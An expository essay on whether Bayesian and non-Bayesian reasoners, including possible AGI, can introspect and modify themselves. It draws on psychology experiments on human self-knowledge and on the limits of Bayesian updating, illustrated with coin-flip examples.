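# Introspection and self-modification in artificial general intelligence, and the limits of Bayesian and non-Bayesian reasoners

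## The question and the concepts it rests on

Introspection means forming accurate beliefs or reports about one's own internal states, in a way that depends on those states. Self-modification means changing one's own memory, program, parameters, goals or way of learning. People can do both to some extent. For example, someone who notices that they tend to believe whoever speaks most confidently can try to break the habit. Psychologists study this capacity as metacognition, philosophers study it as self-knowledge, and computer scientists have been building a limited version of it into programming languages since the 1980s.

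On a common view, a machine that reasons under uncertainty can revise its opinion about tomorrow's weather, but it cannot notice how it forms opinions, doubt that procedure and adopt a better one. The view covers both machines that follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing probabilities when evidence arrives, and machines that do not. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area, might be the exception.

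Whether any of this is true depends on what "noticing", "doubting" and "changing" mean. The view treats at least four abilities as one: reporting one's own states, modelling oneself as part of the world, judging one's own method of reasoning, and changing that method.

### Four abilities that come apart

Some thermostats have a fault light that comes on when the wire to the temperature sensor breaks. The light is an accurate report of an internal state, and the broken wire causes it. But the thermostat contains no description of itself, cannot assess whether 20 degrees is a sensible temperature for switching on the heating, and cannot change that rule.

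A program that prints its own source code is a case of self-reference, in which a system contains or uses a description of itself. The program can do this without containing an endless series of copies within copies, as an English instruction shows: write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following the instruction reproduces it exactly. Such a program has an exact description of itself, which is the hard part of modelling oneself as part of the world, but it has no description of the rest of the world. It also does not report how much it has printed, or evaluate or change anything. A University of Delaware research page, *Machine Self-Reference*, describes a related formal result. Self-reference and the if-then-else branch, treated as building blocks for programs, are independent, meaning that neither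 can produce the other, but together they can produce any control structure.

A statistician who rejects a model is judging a method. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes a study of income and voting in the American states. The first model gave the probability of a Republican vote as $\text{logit}^{-1}(a_s + bx)$, where $x$ is family income in five steps, $a_s$ is the general leaning of state $s$, and $b$ is a single effect of income common to all states. Graphs showed that the fitted curves matched the survey averages poorly. The researchers then let the effect of income differ by state, and found that rich and poor voters were much further apart in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They could reject the first model by looking at graphs, without introspection. A model can also be rejected before there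 is a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi note that physicists at the start of the twentieth century could see that Newtonian physics was in trouble before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

Training can completely change a neural network's method of processing inputs, yet the network need not represent that it is being trained or evaluate whether the result is an improvement. An algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, to reduce the error. This counts as self-modification only if the system is taken to include the training algorithm, which makes the changes.

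### Bayesian and non-Bayesian reasoners

A reasoner, in the broadest sense, is any system that forms beliefs from evidence and can use them to predict or act. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a fixed set of hypotheses, its hypothesis space, and gives each one a probability before it sees any evidence. Those starting probabilities are its prior. The probabilities it holds after taking the evidence into account are its posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

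$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the reasoner's prior is 0.9 for fair and 0.1 for two-headed. The coin then lands heads three times in a row, which has probability 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed. The posterior for two-headed is therefore $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.125)$, or about 0.47. If the next toss landed tails, the posterior would fall to zero.

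The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* splits the same step into zeroing and rescaling. Before the tosses, the combination "fair coin, three heads" had probability 0.1125 and "two-headed coin, three heads" had 0.1. After seeing three heads, the reasoner sets the probability of every combination that includes a tail to zero, then scales up the two remaining probabilities until they sum to 1, keeping their ratio the same.

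If the coin is bent and lands heads 70 per cent of the time, no run of tosses will lead this reasoner to conclude this, because its hypothesis space does not include that possibility. The space can, however, include hypotheses about the reasoner's own workings, such as "The camera through which I see the coin is broken", each with a prior and a posterior like any other. The definition fixes the hypothesis space and the rule. Gelman and Shalizi accordingly distinguish the "Bayesian agent", a fiction that learns only by conditioning on data, from the statistician who employs it and can discard it. A statistician who uses Bayes' rule and later discards the model is not a Bayesian reasoner in the strict sense.

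"Non-Bayesian" covers various approaches grouped together because they are not Bayesian. They include default logic, which draws conclusions that later information may cancel; belief functions, which can leave some belief uncommitted between hypotheses; logical induction, which assigns improving probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted; and rules for revising all-or-nothing beliefs. Historically, Bayesian and non-Bayesian approaches are not sharply separated. *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* (Lin, 2022) traces the standard axioms for revising all-or-nothing beliefs to work by Harper and Levi within the Bayesian tradition.

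Language models are non-Bayesian because of how they form their predictions, regardless of how good those predictions are. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. It outputs probabilities, but training adjusts the network's weights to reduce prediction error. Training does not start from an explicit prior over a set of hypotheses and condition that prior on the text. A model may still behave much like a Bayesian reasoner on some tasks.

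Any AGI that forms beliefs from evidence will be either Bayesian or non-Bayesian. The common view, as usually stated, is that no reasoner of either kind could ever examine its own reasoning but an AGI might, which is a contradiction. To be consistent, the view has to be a claim about the reasoners people have built or described so far, plus a guess about later ones. Counterexamples could then refute that claim one ability at a time.

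The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines it as an AI system at least as intelligent as people across a broad range of mental work. It also gives Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Other definitions differ over which tasks count, and some writers complain that any list of tasks leaves out self-understanding. Adding self-understanding to the definition would not help, because it would make the common view's hope for AGI true by definition. Everitt and colleagues note that the most intelligent agent on Legg and Hutter's scale is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that applies Bayesian reasoning to the whole history of its actions and observations, so great intelligence in that sense evidently does not free an agent from Bayes' rule.

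### What counts as introspection

The counterpart of introspection in programming is called reflection. An ordinary program uses values in memory, for example by adding two numbers and comparing the total with a limit. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values, or of its own rules, and act on them. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, showed how to construct a system that reasons about its own inferential processes. *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (Maes, 1987) gives a general definition. A reflective system contains structures that represent aspects of itself, and these are causally connected, in both directions, to what they represent. Maes illustrates causal connection with a program that steers a robot arm. Pushing the arm updates its stored position, and the program can move the arm by changing that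 position. In a reflective system, the stored data represent the program itself instead of an arm.

Reflection is useful for routine programming tasks, such as making a rule-based system print each rule as it applies it. In a reflective language, the programmer can do this by adding one rule about rules: if a rule has the highest priority, print it along with the data that match its conditions. Without reflection, the programmer must rewrite either every rule or the interpreter that runs them. In many of the languages that Maes surveyed, the self-description is the program that runs the system, so it cannot be wrong. Neither people nor neural networks have such a guarantee of accuracy about themselves. Using the same code to run and describe the system has a drawback, which is that the code must be both efficient to run and easy to reason about.

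For systems without the guarantee, researchers disagree over what should count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a language model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes the person and shows them the reading. The person correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused the report through the thermometer, so the report meets the lightweight definition, even though anyone else in the room could have made the same report by reading the thermometer.

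The sleeper lacks privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) follows the philosophical literature in describing this as a way of knowing one's current mental states that differs from how others know them. Song and colleagues turn this into a test, under which a process is introspective if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) finds this definition more compelling, and would reserve the word "introspection" for access to one's own internal states, as distinct from self-modelling in general.

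The lightweight definition still has some support. Comșa and Shanahan point to theories on which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by applying the same theory of mind to themselves. If those theories are right, requiring privileged access might disqualify much human self-knowledge. But the requirement makes sense for a machine's self-reports, because a report that an outsider could have produced just as easily from the same text adds nothing to what the outsider already had.

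Privileged access is still not enough to capture what the programmers meant. The thermostat's fault light arguably has it, since an outsider would need to open the case to find the broken wire. Song and colleagues anticipate this kind of case and suggest amending their definition to exclude very low-level states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add a further condition, second-order representation, meaning an internal state that is *about* another internal state and does not merely vary with it. Every layer of a language model computes on the activity of earlier layers, much as an ordinary program uses values in memory, so computing on internal states cannot be what distinguishes introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activity in some layer exceeds a threshold. The sentence might be reliably true, but the mechanism,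 like the fault light, would only respond to an internal state without representing it.

Singh and colleagues offer no decisive test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes any state represent another, but they list signs that would strengthen the case. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other processes should use it, for example to hedge an answer. It should also be separable from its usual cue, high activity, so that it stays off when activity is high for harmless reasons and responds to tampering that doesn't raise activity. A thermostat would move a little closer to introspection by the second sign if, on detecting the broken wire, it switched to a spare sensor and ran the boiler more cautiously.

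None of this settles whether a system is conscious. People's reports of their inner states are the usual evidence that they have experiences, so it is easy to infer that a system that reports its states accurately also feels something. Comșa and Shanahan write of "internal states" where others write "mental states" to avoid that inference. Access is a functional matter of which information reaches which process, and an engineer can in principle trace the route. A machine could have excellent access to its own workings without having any experience. It is also possible for a creature to have experiences that it has no means of reporting.

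### What a system can change, and what starts the change

"Changing one's method" is as vague a phrase as "knowing one's own mind", because a system can change at several layers, and a change at one may leave the others unchanged.

| Layer | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Memory | An agent stores a note that it will read tomorrow |
| Instructions | It rewrites the standing checklist that directs its work |
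| Weights | Further training alters the strengths of a network's connections |
| Architecture | The network gains, loses or rearranges components |
| Goals | A new objective replaces the one the system was pursuing |
| Learning rule | The procedure that adjusts the weights itself becomes different |

Any system that learns modifies itself at the layer of memory, and a Bayesian reasoner does so each time it replaces a prior with a posterior. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) divides the parts of an agent into fixed elements, which learning never changes; transient elements, such as a network's momentary activity, which vanish when a task ends; and learned elements, which feedback changes and which persist. In these terms, a Bayesian reasoner's probabilities are learned, but the common view is about its hypothesis space and updating rule, which are fixed.

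Changes to a system also differ in who or what starts them. An engineer may decide to retrain a network, or a built-in algorithm may adjust the weights after every example without anyone deciding to. The environment may also cause the change. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, observe that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can alter the memory, whereas theoretical models such as AIXI typically assume a perfect record. Finally, the system may reason about what would work better and change itself accordingly, which is the only case that resembles a person setting out to break a bad habit.

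A game-playing program that learns by playing against itself falls between the built-in algorithm and the deliberate edit. It produces the experience it learns from, so its actions shape what it becomes, though it never changes its own code. Schaul counts this as self-improvement if performance rises, and reserves "recursive self-modification" for agents whose actions change their own internals. Feedback separates improvement from mere modification by giving the changes a direction. A program that learns by trial and reward can use feedback to correct its behaviour but has no comparable way to correct the feedback, so if the reward is wrong, it gets better at the wrong thing.

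Schaul also argues that making more of a system modifiable can only raise the ceiling on its performance, because the system could always set the newly modifiable parts back to their old values. This is sound as a claim about the ceiling, but it doesn't guarantee how well the system will perform, and Schaul concedes that the dynamics of learning might hinder a return to the old settings. Even an agent that could inspect and rewrite all its own code could not modify everything, because it would still be bound by the primitive operations of its hardware and, ultimately, by the laws of physics.

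## What human self-reflection can and cannot do

According to the common view, machines fall short of people in self-knowledge. Psychologists have tested people's self-knowledge by influencing a person's choice in a controlled way and then asking for the reasons behind it.

### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, perhaps because they tend to look along the row before choosing. None gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

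In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the answers the pairs hinted at, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

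Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they made a pendulum by tying a weight to a cord, yet fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, and all of them credited that cue, although he had found that it didn't help.

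Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible, as an onlooker would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by varying five facts in a job applicant's file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilt coffee during the interview. Women who read the file rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the other women's guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports were inaccurate (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the guesses were no better. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Song and colleagues later proposed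 a similar test of privileged access for machines.

These studies have weaknesses. Each correlation compares group averages over only five facts, so it would barely change if one reader correctly reported that she was unusually hard on clumsy people. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though their own predictions of what would influence people were no better), and they grant that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection is properly about the process. A shopper might describe that process accurately without knowing what caused her choice. That may be right, but anyone who wants to correct a bias needs to know the cause.

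Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their sensations, plans and focus of attention, but doubt that people have access to the processes that produce these. For example, people asked for their mother's maiden name can recall it but cannot say how they retrieved it.

### Defending choices one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included those who claimed afterwards to have noticed. People were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different.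 The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

Some people justified their choice by citing a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others said they liked the smile while looking at a solemn face, so they retained some trace of their original choice. Independent raters rated explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones.

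*Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in a Swedish supermarket, using jars with a lid and a different filling at each end. Shoppers detected about a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Shoppers who were promised their chosen product as a gift were no better at detecting swaps, and with tea they noticed less often (20 per cent against 46).

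When someone explains a choice by citing the dark hair of a woman they rejected, the explanation cannot depend on the state that produced the choice, so it is not introspection. This does not show that people also invent their ordinary explanations. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, asked 30 people to attend to either a face or a spiral, overlaid on a screen, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A decoder inferred from the recordings which image each person was attending to, and the screen then displayed either that result or, on a quarter of trials, the opposite. People's reports reflected both the brain signal and the display. False reports were most common when the signal was weak and variable, and people made them with more confidence than true ones. But the decoder was right only about 78 per cent of the time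 when tested, and it would make most of its mistakes when the signal was weak, so some of these confident "false" reports may be true ones that it scored wrongly.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for real self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 for the average participant, at 0.86 in a repeat with fresh choices, and at 0.57 when the choices were between films. About half the participants in the housing studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high (0.75 and 0.82) without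 them. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, were clearly worse at judging the weights. A sample of decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for the housing task.

This is the comparison Nisbett and Wilson asked for, and the result was the opposite of what they predicted. However, the conditions favoured accurate self-reports, because the attributes were in plain view and participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. People who deliberately weigh listed factors can often say how they weighed them, but they can still miss an influence that does not look like a reason, such as an item's place in a row.

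### Knowing when one is right

A person who cannot explain an answer may still know how likely it is to be right. Measuring this takes some care, because it is easy to confuse skill at a task with knowledge of that skill. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) distinguishes a type 1 task, such as saying whether a faint patch is on a screen, from the type 2 task of saying how confident one is in that answer.

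The standard measure of skill at the type 1 task is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of patches that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of blank screens on which they report a patch. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a distance along a standard bell curve. Someone who says "yes" to 84 per cent of patches and 16 per cent of blanks has a $d'$ of about 2, while someone who guesses has a $d'$ of 0. Saying "yes" more readily raises both rates but, if the model holds, leaves $d'$ unchanged. The formula therefore separates the ability to see patches from the willingness to report them.

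The correlation between confidence and accuracy is the obvious but misleading measure for the type 2 task, as Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*. A shy person may rate every answer as a guess even though they can tell their good answers from their bad ones, and the correlation will miss that ability. The correlation also depends on skill at the task itself. If someone performs at chance, their correct answers are flukes, and self-knowledge cannot pick them out. Applying the $d'$ formula to confidence ratings doesn't work either, because it assumes that the internal signals behind right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, which they do not.

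Maniscalco and Lau work backwards from a person's confidence ratings. Given the person's $d'$ and their readiness to say "yes", the model determines how well an ideal judge's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. One can therefore calculate the $d'$ that an ideal judge would have needed to produce the person's actual ratings, which is called meta-$d'$. Two people who both have a $d'$ of 2 are equally good at seeing patches. If one has a meta-$d'$ of 2, they use all the available evidence when judging their own answers. If the other has a meta-$d'$ of 1.4, their ratio, meta-$d'/d'$, is 0.7, and they lose 30 per cent of that evidence.

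People have this kind of self-knowledge, but it is imperfect. Fleming and Lau report that studies of memory, perception and decision-making largely support an observation by Henmon, an early experimenter, that confidence generally rises with accuracy but is not a reliable guide to it. Insight into one's performance is also distinct from a modest view of one's ability. *Skill and self-knowledge* discusses the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves, which many attribute to their inability to recognise their own errors. Work on movement and memory tasks suggested that unskilled people have less insight, but that this is not why they overrate themselves.

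People can have accurate confidence in their answers without observing their own reasoning. In Maniscalco and Lau's model, a single internal signal produces both the answer and the confidence. The further the signal is from the threshold for saying "yes", the surer the person is. This confidence can usefully warn of error without any second-order representation of how the person reached the answer, a point Singh and colleagues have since used to challenge experiments with language models.

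### Four accounts of self-knowledge

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own mental states. David Armstrong held that they have an inner sense, which scans mental states somewhat as the eyes scan a room. Sydney Shoemaker objected that any sense can be missing, so if Armstrong were right, a rational person with ordinary beliefs could lack this inner sense and learn what they believed only by watching what they did. Shoemaker thought such a person impossible, because being rational already involves some awareness of what one believes.

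David Rosenthal replaces the scanner with a higher-order thought, so that being aware of one's anger is having the thought that one is angry. But such a thought can occur without the state it describes, as when a choice-blind participant thinks "I preferred this one". An account of self-knowledge therefore needs to explain why these thoughts are usually accurate, beyond the fact that they occur.

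Peter Carruthers argues that people interpret themselves by the same means they use to interpret others. This would explain confabulation, since an interpreter can be sincerely mistaken. The result of Morris and colleagues poses a problem for this view, because people knew their own weights better than observers who had seen the same choices. Carruthers could answer that people can also interpret evidence that no observer has, such as the words and images that went through their heads as they chose.

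Alex Byrne's account requires the least looking inward. On this account, people find out whether they believe it will rain by considering whether it will rain. This explains why such questions are usually so easy to answer. However, the procedure may create a belief instead of finding one. Someone who wonders whether they believe Peru is larger than Egypt may think it over and form an opinion they did not have a minute earlier.

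The experiments do not show which of these accounts is right, and different kinds of self-knowledge may well work differently. For example, people can use Byrne's procedure to find out what they believe about the weather, but looking at the sky will not help them find out why they trust one forecaster more than another.

### Whether reflection makes people more accurate

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith concludes from studies of confabulation that reflection is an ordinary way of forming beliefs, as fallible as any other. In *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, Nagel (2024) quotes the slogan "There is no second-order magic". According to Kornblith, people who examine a belief feel they are giving it an extra check, but far more often than not they end up endorsing it and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

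Nagel agrees that people overestimate their access to their own reasons, but argues that reflection has a social use. Someone who has just worked through a sum can remember the steps and report them correctly. Even when the reasoning was bad, spelling it out lets other people find the mistake, since people tend to put little effort into their own arguments but judge other people's strictly. Nagel cites an experiment by Moshman and Geil in which small groups did far better than individuals on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. This was true even when the group members began by arguing over two wrong answers.

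The reply defends reflection mainly as a contribution to a conversation, so it leaves much of Kornblith's criticism of solitary reflection unanswered, though Nagel adds that a person alone can imagine what an opponent would say. The research on confidence also provides some support for reflecting alone, since someone whose doubts even roughly track their errors will catch more mistakes by rechecking the answers they are least sure of than by rechecking at random.

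### Changing one's own thinking

People can adopt new methods, habits and concepts. One puzzle describes a woman called Linda as a very typical feminist. Many people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Nagel describes a study in which Moutier and Houdé gave people 20-minute tutorials before problems of this sort. Teaching the rules of logic and probability did not help, but teaching people to distrust the first answer that came to mind helped a great deal, apparently because they already knew the rules and needed a habit that gave them time to apply them. The study shows that people can acquire such a habit quickly, although here the researchers, rather than the people they taught, worked out what was going wrong.

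People left to diagnose themselves may pick the wrong cause. Storms and Nisbett interviewed insomniacs, who tended to blame stress or anxiety and overlook things like an overheated bedroom or irregular hours. Nisbett and Wilson point out that such a theory is hard to give up, because a sleepless night seems to confirm it, and after a good night the insomniac can say that the stress must have been exhausting. But people can correct a bias they have never noticed in themselves. For example, a shopper who has read about the stockings experiment can examine the next row in random order.

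All these changes are indirect. Practice alters the connections between a person's neurons, much as training alters a network's weights, but nobody can read the strength of a connection in their own brain or set it to a chosen value. Drugs and surgery act on the brain more directly, but too crudely to install a particular belief or skill. People mostly change themselves by choosing what to practise, what to read, whom to argue with and what to write down as a reminder.

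### What people have of each ability

People can usually report what they are sensing, attending to and intending, and the steps of conscious reasoning they have just completed. When they have deliberately compared several factors, they can often report how they weighed them, and more accurately than an informed observer could. But they have no general access to the processes behind their choices, and a false explanation of a choice can feel just like a true one.

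*Modelling oneself as part of the world.* People think of themselves as having bodies, reputations and futures, and can plan around their own weaknesses. This self-model is incomplete and contains the same errors as their beliefs about people in general. Latané and Darley found that the more bystanders there are, the less likely each one is to help someone in distress. People who were told about the experiments predicted that other bystanders would not affect anyone's behaviour, including their own.

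*Judging one's own method of reasoning.* People can tell better than chance which of their answers are likely to be wrong. They can also judge a method as a whole, as a statistician does when rejecting a model, but they do this most reliably with an outside test or a critic.

People can replace explicit methods of reasoning at will and habits by practice, and they can learn concepts they previously lacked. They cannot inspect or edit the neural connections that produce their thinking, or choose the biological rules by which those connections change.

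## Why Bayesian updating cannot question its own assumptions

Someone who doubts a method of reasoning can look for an outside test or a critic. A well-known argument concludes that neither would help a Bayesian reasoner, because Bayes' rule gives it no way to act on what they reveal:

1. Updating only moves probability among hypotheses already in the hypothesis space.
2. A hypothesis with zero probability keeps zero probability, whatever the evidence.
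3. The prior and the updating rule are inputs to the calculation, not hypotheses whose probabilities it changes.
4. Therefore no evidence can lead the reasoner to conclude that its whole framework is wrong.

Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero. Because the probabilities of its hypotheses must sum to 1, the reasoner is also certain from the start that one of them is true, and conditioning cannot lower a probability of 1. Gelman and Shalizi point out that, oddly, a Bayesian scientist who comes to accept a new theory must have given it some probability before anyone had stated it.

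The calculation breaks down when the observations are impossible under every hypothesis. If the only hypotheses are that a coin always lands heads or always lands tails, a head followed by a tail makes the formula divide zero by zero. This reveals a fault in the assumptions but does not provide new probabilities. It seldom happens, because most statistical hypotheses allow some chance of any result.

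The third step is the weakest, because a designer could add hypotheses about the reasoner's own prior, and several replies start there. The argument's scope also matters outside statistics. Sebastian Benthall, for example, has used the fixed prior to argue against unlimited self-improvement by AI.

### A coin that alternates

Suppose a reasoner assumes a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and gives each hypothesis a prior of 0.5. The coin actually always alternates between heads and tails. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.6 hypothesis by 0.6/0.4, and the tail that follows multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, which cancels the change.

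| Flips so far | Probability of the 0.6 hypothesis | Forecast of heads | Next flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | Heads |
| H | 0.6 | 0.52 | Tails |
| H T | 0.5 | 0.5 | Heads |
| H T H | 0.6 | 0.52 | Tails |

This repeats forever. After a million flips, the reasoner still forecasts heads with probability 0.5 when the next flip is heads and 0.52 when it is tails.

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under certain technical conditions, a Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to its posterior eventually settling on the truth. Gelman and Shalizi point out that the reasoner is certain of this even when the truth is outside its hypothesis space.

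They also describe what happens to the posterior in such cases. Roughly, after $n$ observations,

$$p(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \approx p(\theta)\,e^{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^*)}$$

Here $d(\theta)$ measures how much worse hypothesis $\theta$ predicts each observation, on average, than the true process would, and $d^*$ is the lowest value of $d$ in the hypothesis space. Probability therefore collects on the least bad hypothesis. The two coin hypotheses are equally bad, so it doesn't collect on either. If the second hypothesis put the chance at 0.55 instead of 0.6, it would be slightly less bad, and after 1,000 alternating flips the reasoner would favour it by nearly five million to one. Growing confidence in one hypothesis therefore doesn't show that any of them is right.

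Now add a third hypothesis, "each flip differs from the last", with a prior of 0.01 and even odds on the first flip, and shrink the other two priors to 0.495 each. Ten alternating flips have probability 0.5 on the new hypothesis and $0.24^5$, or about 0.0008, on each of the old ones. Its posterior is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.24^5} \approx 0.86$$

After twenty flips, the probability of the new hypothesis is above 0.999. Updating identifies the pattern quickly, but only because someone supplied the hypothesis. If the coin instead repeats two heads followed by two tails, the probability of the new hypothesis falls to zero at the second flip, and the other two hypotheses return to equal odds after every fourth flip.

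A reasoner that adds a "none of the above" hypothesis to cover all such cases can update on it only if it knows how probable the data would be if that hypothesis were true. If it spreads the probability evenly over all sequences of flips, the hypothesis is equivalent to that of a fair coin and will never predict an alternation. Gelman and Shalizi add that including such a hypothesis can substantially change the probabilities of all the others.

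### Checking a model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi's own remedy, as in the study of income and voting, is to check the model against the data. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate new data sets of the same size, and compares them with the real one. The comparison can be a graph or a number, $T$, chosen so that high values indicate a poor fit. In the second case the statistician calculates how often the simulated data, $y^{\text{rep}}$, score at least as high as the real data, $y$:

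$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \geq T(y) \mid y\big)$$

For the coin, $T$ could be the number of times the result changes from one flip to the next. Ten alternating flips contain nine changes. The model fitted with only the two original hypotheses produces about four changes on average, and nine in only about one simulation in 630. A statistician who saw this would suspect the model even without having thought of alternation as a hypothesis.

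But they would have to think of counting changes between heads and tails. Counting heads would give five in ten flips, as the model predicts. Model checking therefore also depends on imagination, though it demands less than updating does. A vague suspicion that successive flips might be related is enough to suggest a test, whereas a new hypothesis needs a prior and a probability for every possible sequence. Statisticians dispute whether such checks are powerful enough to be useful, but Gelman and Shalizi observe that all sides accept the aim of rejecting a model without having a specific alternative.

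A good check can also show what is wrong with a model. In a study of American state legislatures, Gelman and a colleague first assumed that redrawing electoral districts shifted the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that the advantage before an election predicted the advantage afterwards much less well where districts had been redrawn. They revised the model and concluded instead that redistricting mainly reduced bias towards either party.

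*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this approach "falsificationist Bayesianism", after Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute its theories. The simulations use ordinary Bayesian probabilities, but discarding the model falls outside updating because Bayes' rule never removes all the hypotheses at once.

In Gelman and Shalizi's account a person takes that step, but a program could too. It could run an updating routine, simulate data from the result, count changes and other features, and switch to a larger family of models when the fit is poor. Such a program would not be a Bayesian reasoner in the strict sense. The argument therefore applies to machines that only update, and does not settle what a machine could do if updating were only one part of it.

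### Enlarging the prior

A committed Bayesian can reply that anyone willing to consider other models should have included them in the first place. One way to do this is to put a prior over priors, which statisticians call a hierarchical prior. Suppose the reasoner is unsure whether alternating coins exist. It considers one prior that gives alternation 0.02 and another that gives it zero, and thinks each prior equally likely to be the right one. Averaging them gives

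$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.01$$

This gives the same prior probability as the earlier repair, and so leads to the same posterior. A hierarchy of priors always averages out to a single prior over the hypotheses at the bottom. If every candidate prior assigns zero probability to a hypothesis, the average also assigns it zero.

A hierarchy of priors is still useful because a reasoner that examines many coins can learn which candidate prior describes coins better and start with a better opinion about the next one. It thereby revises an assumption that a simpler reasoner would have kept fixed. But the list of candidate priors and their initial weights are new assumptions, which updating takes for granted in the same way.

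Making the prior more flexible doesn't necessarily help. If the prior allows the chance of heads to be any number from 0 to 1, a reasoner watching the alternating coin will become more and more confident that the chance is one half. Under every hypothesis in that infinite space, the flips are independent, which is false. Gelman and Shalizi similarly warn that very flexible statistical models still assume independence in ways that are hard to defend except as approximations. They think a prior covering everything compatible with a scientist's knowledge would be too unwieldy to use.

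The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer program could generate or predict, so nobody has to add a hypothesis such as alternating heads and tails. The prior gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. If the program for alternation is 20 bits longer than the one for a fair coin, it starts with about a millionth of the fair coin's weight. Each flip that continues the alternation doubles the odds of alternation against a fair coin, so about twenty such flips make up the difference.

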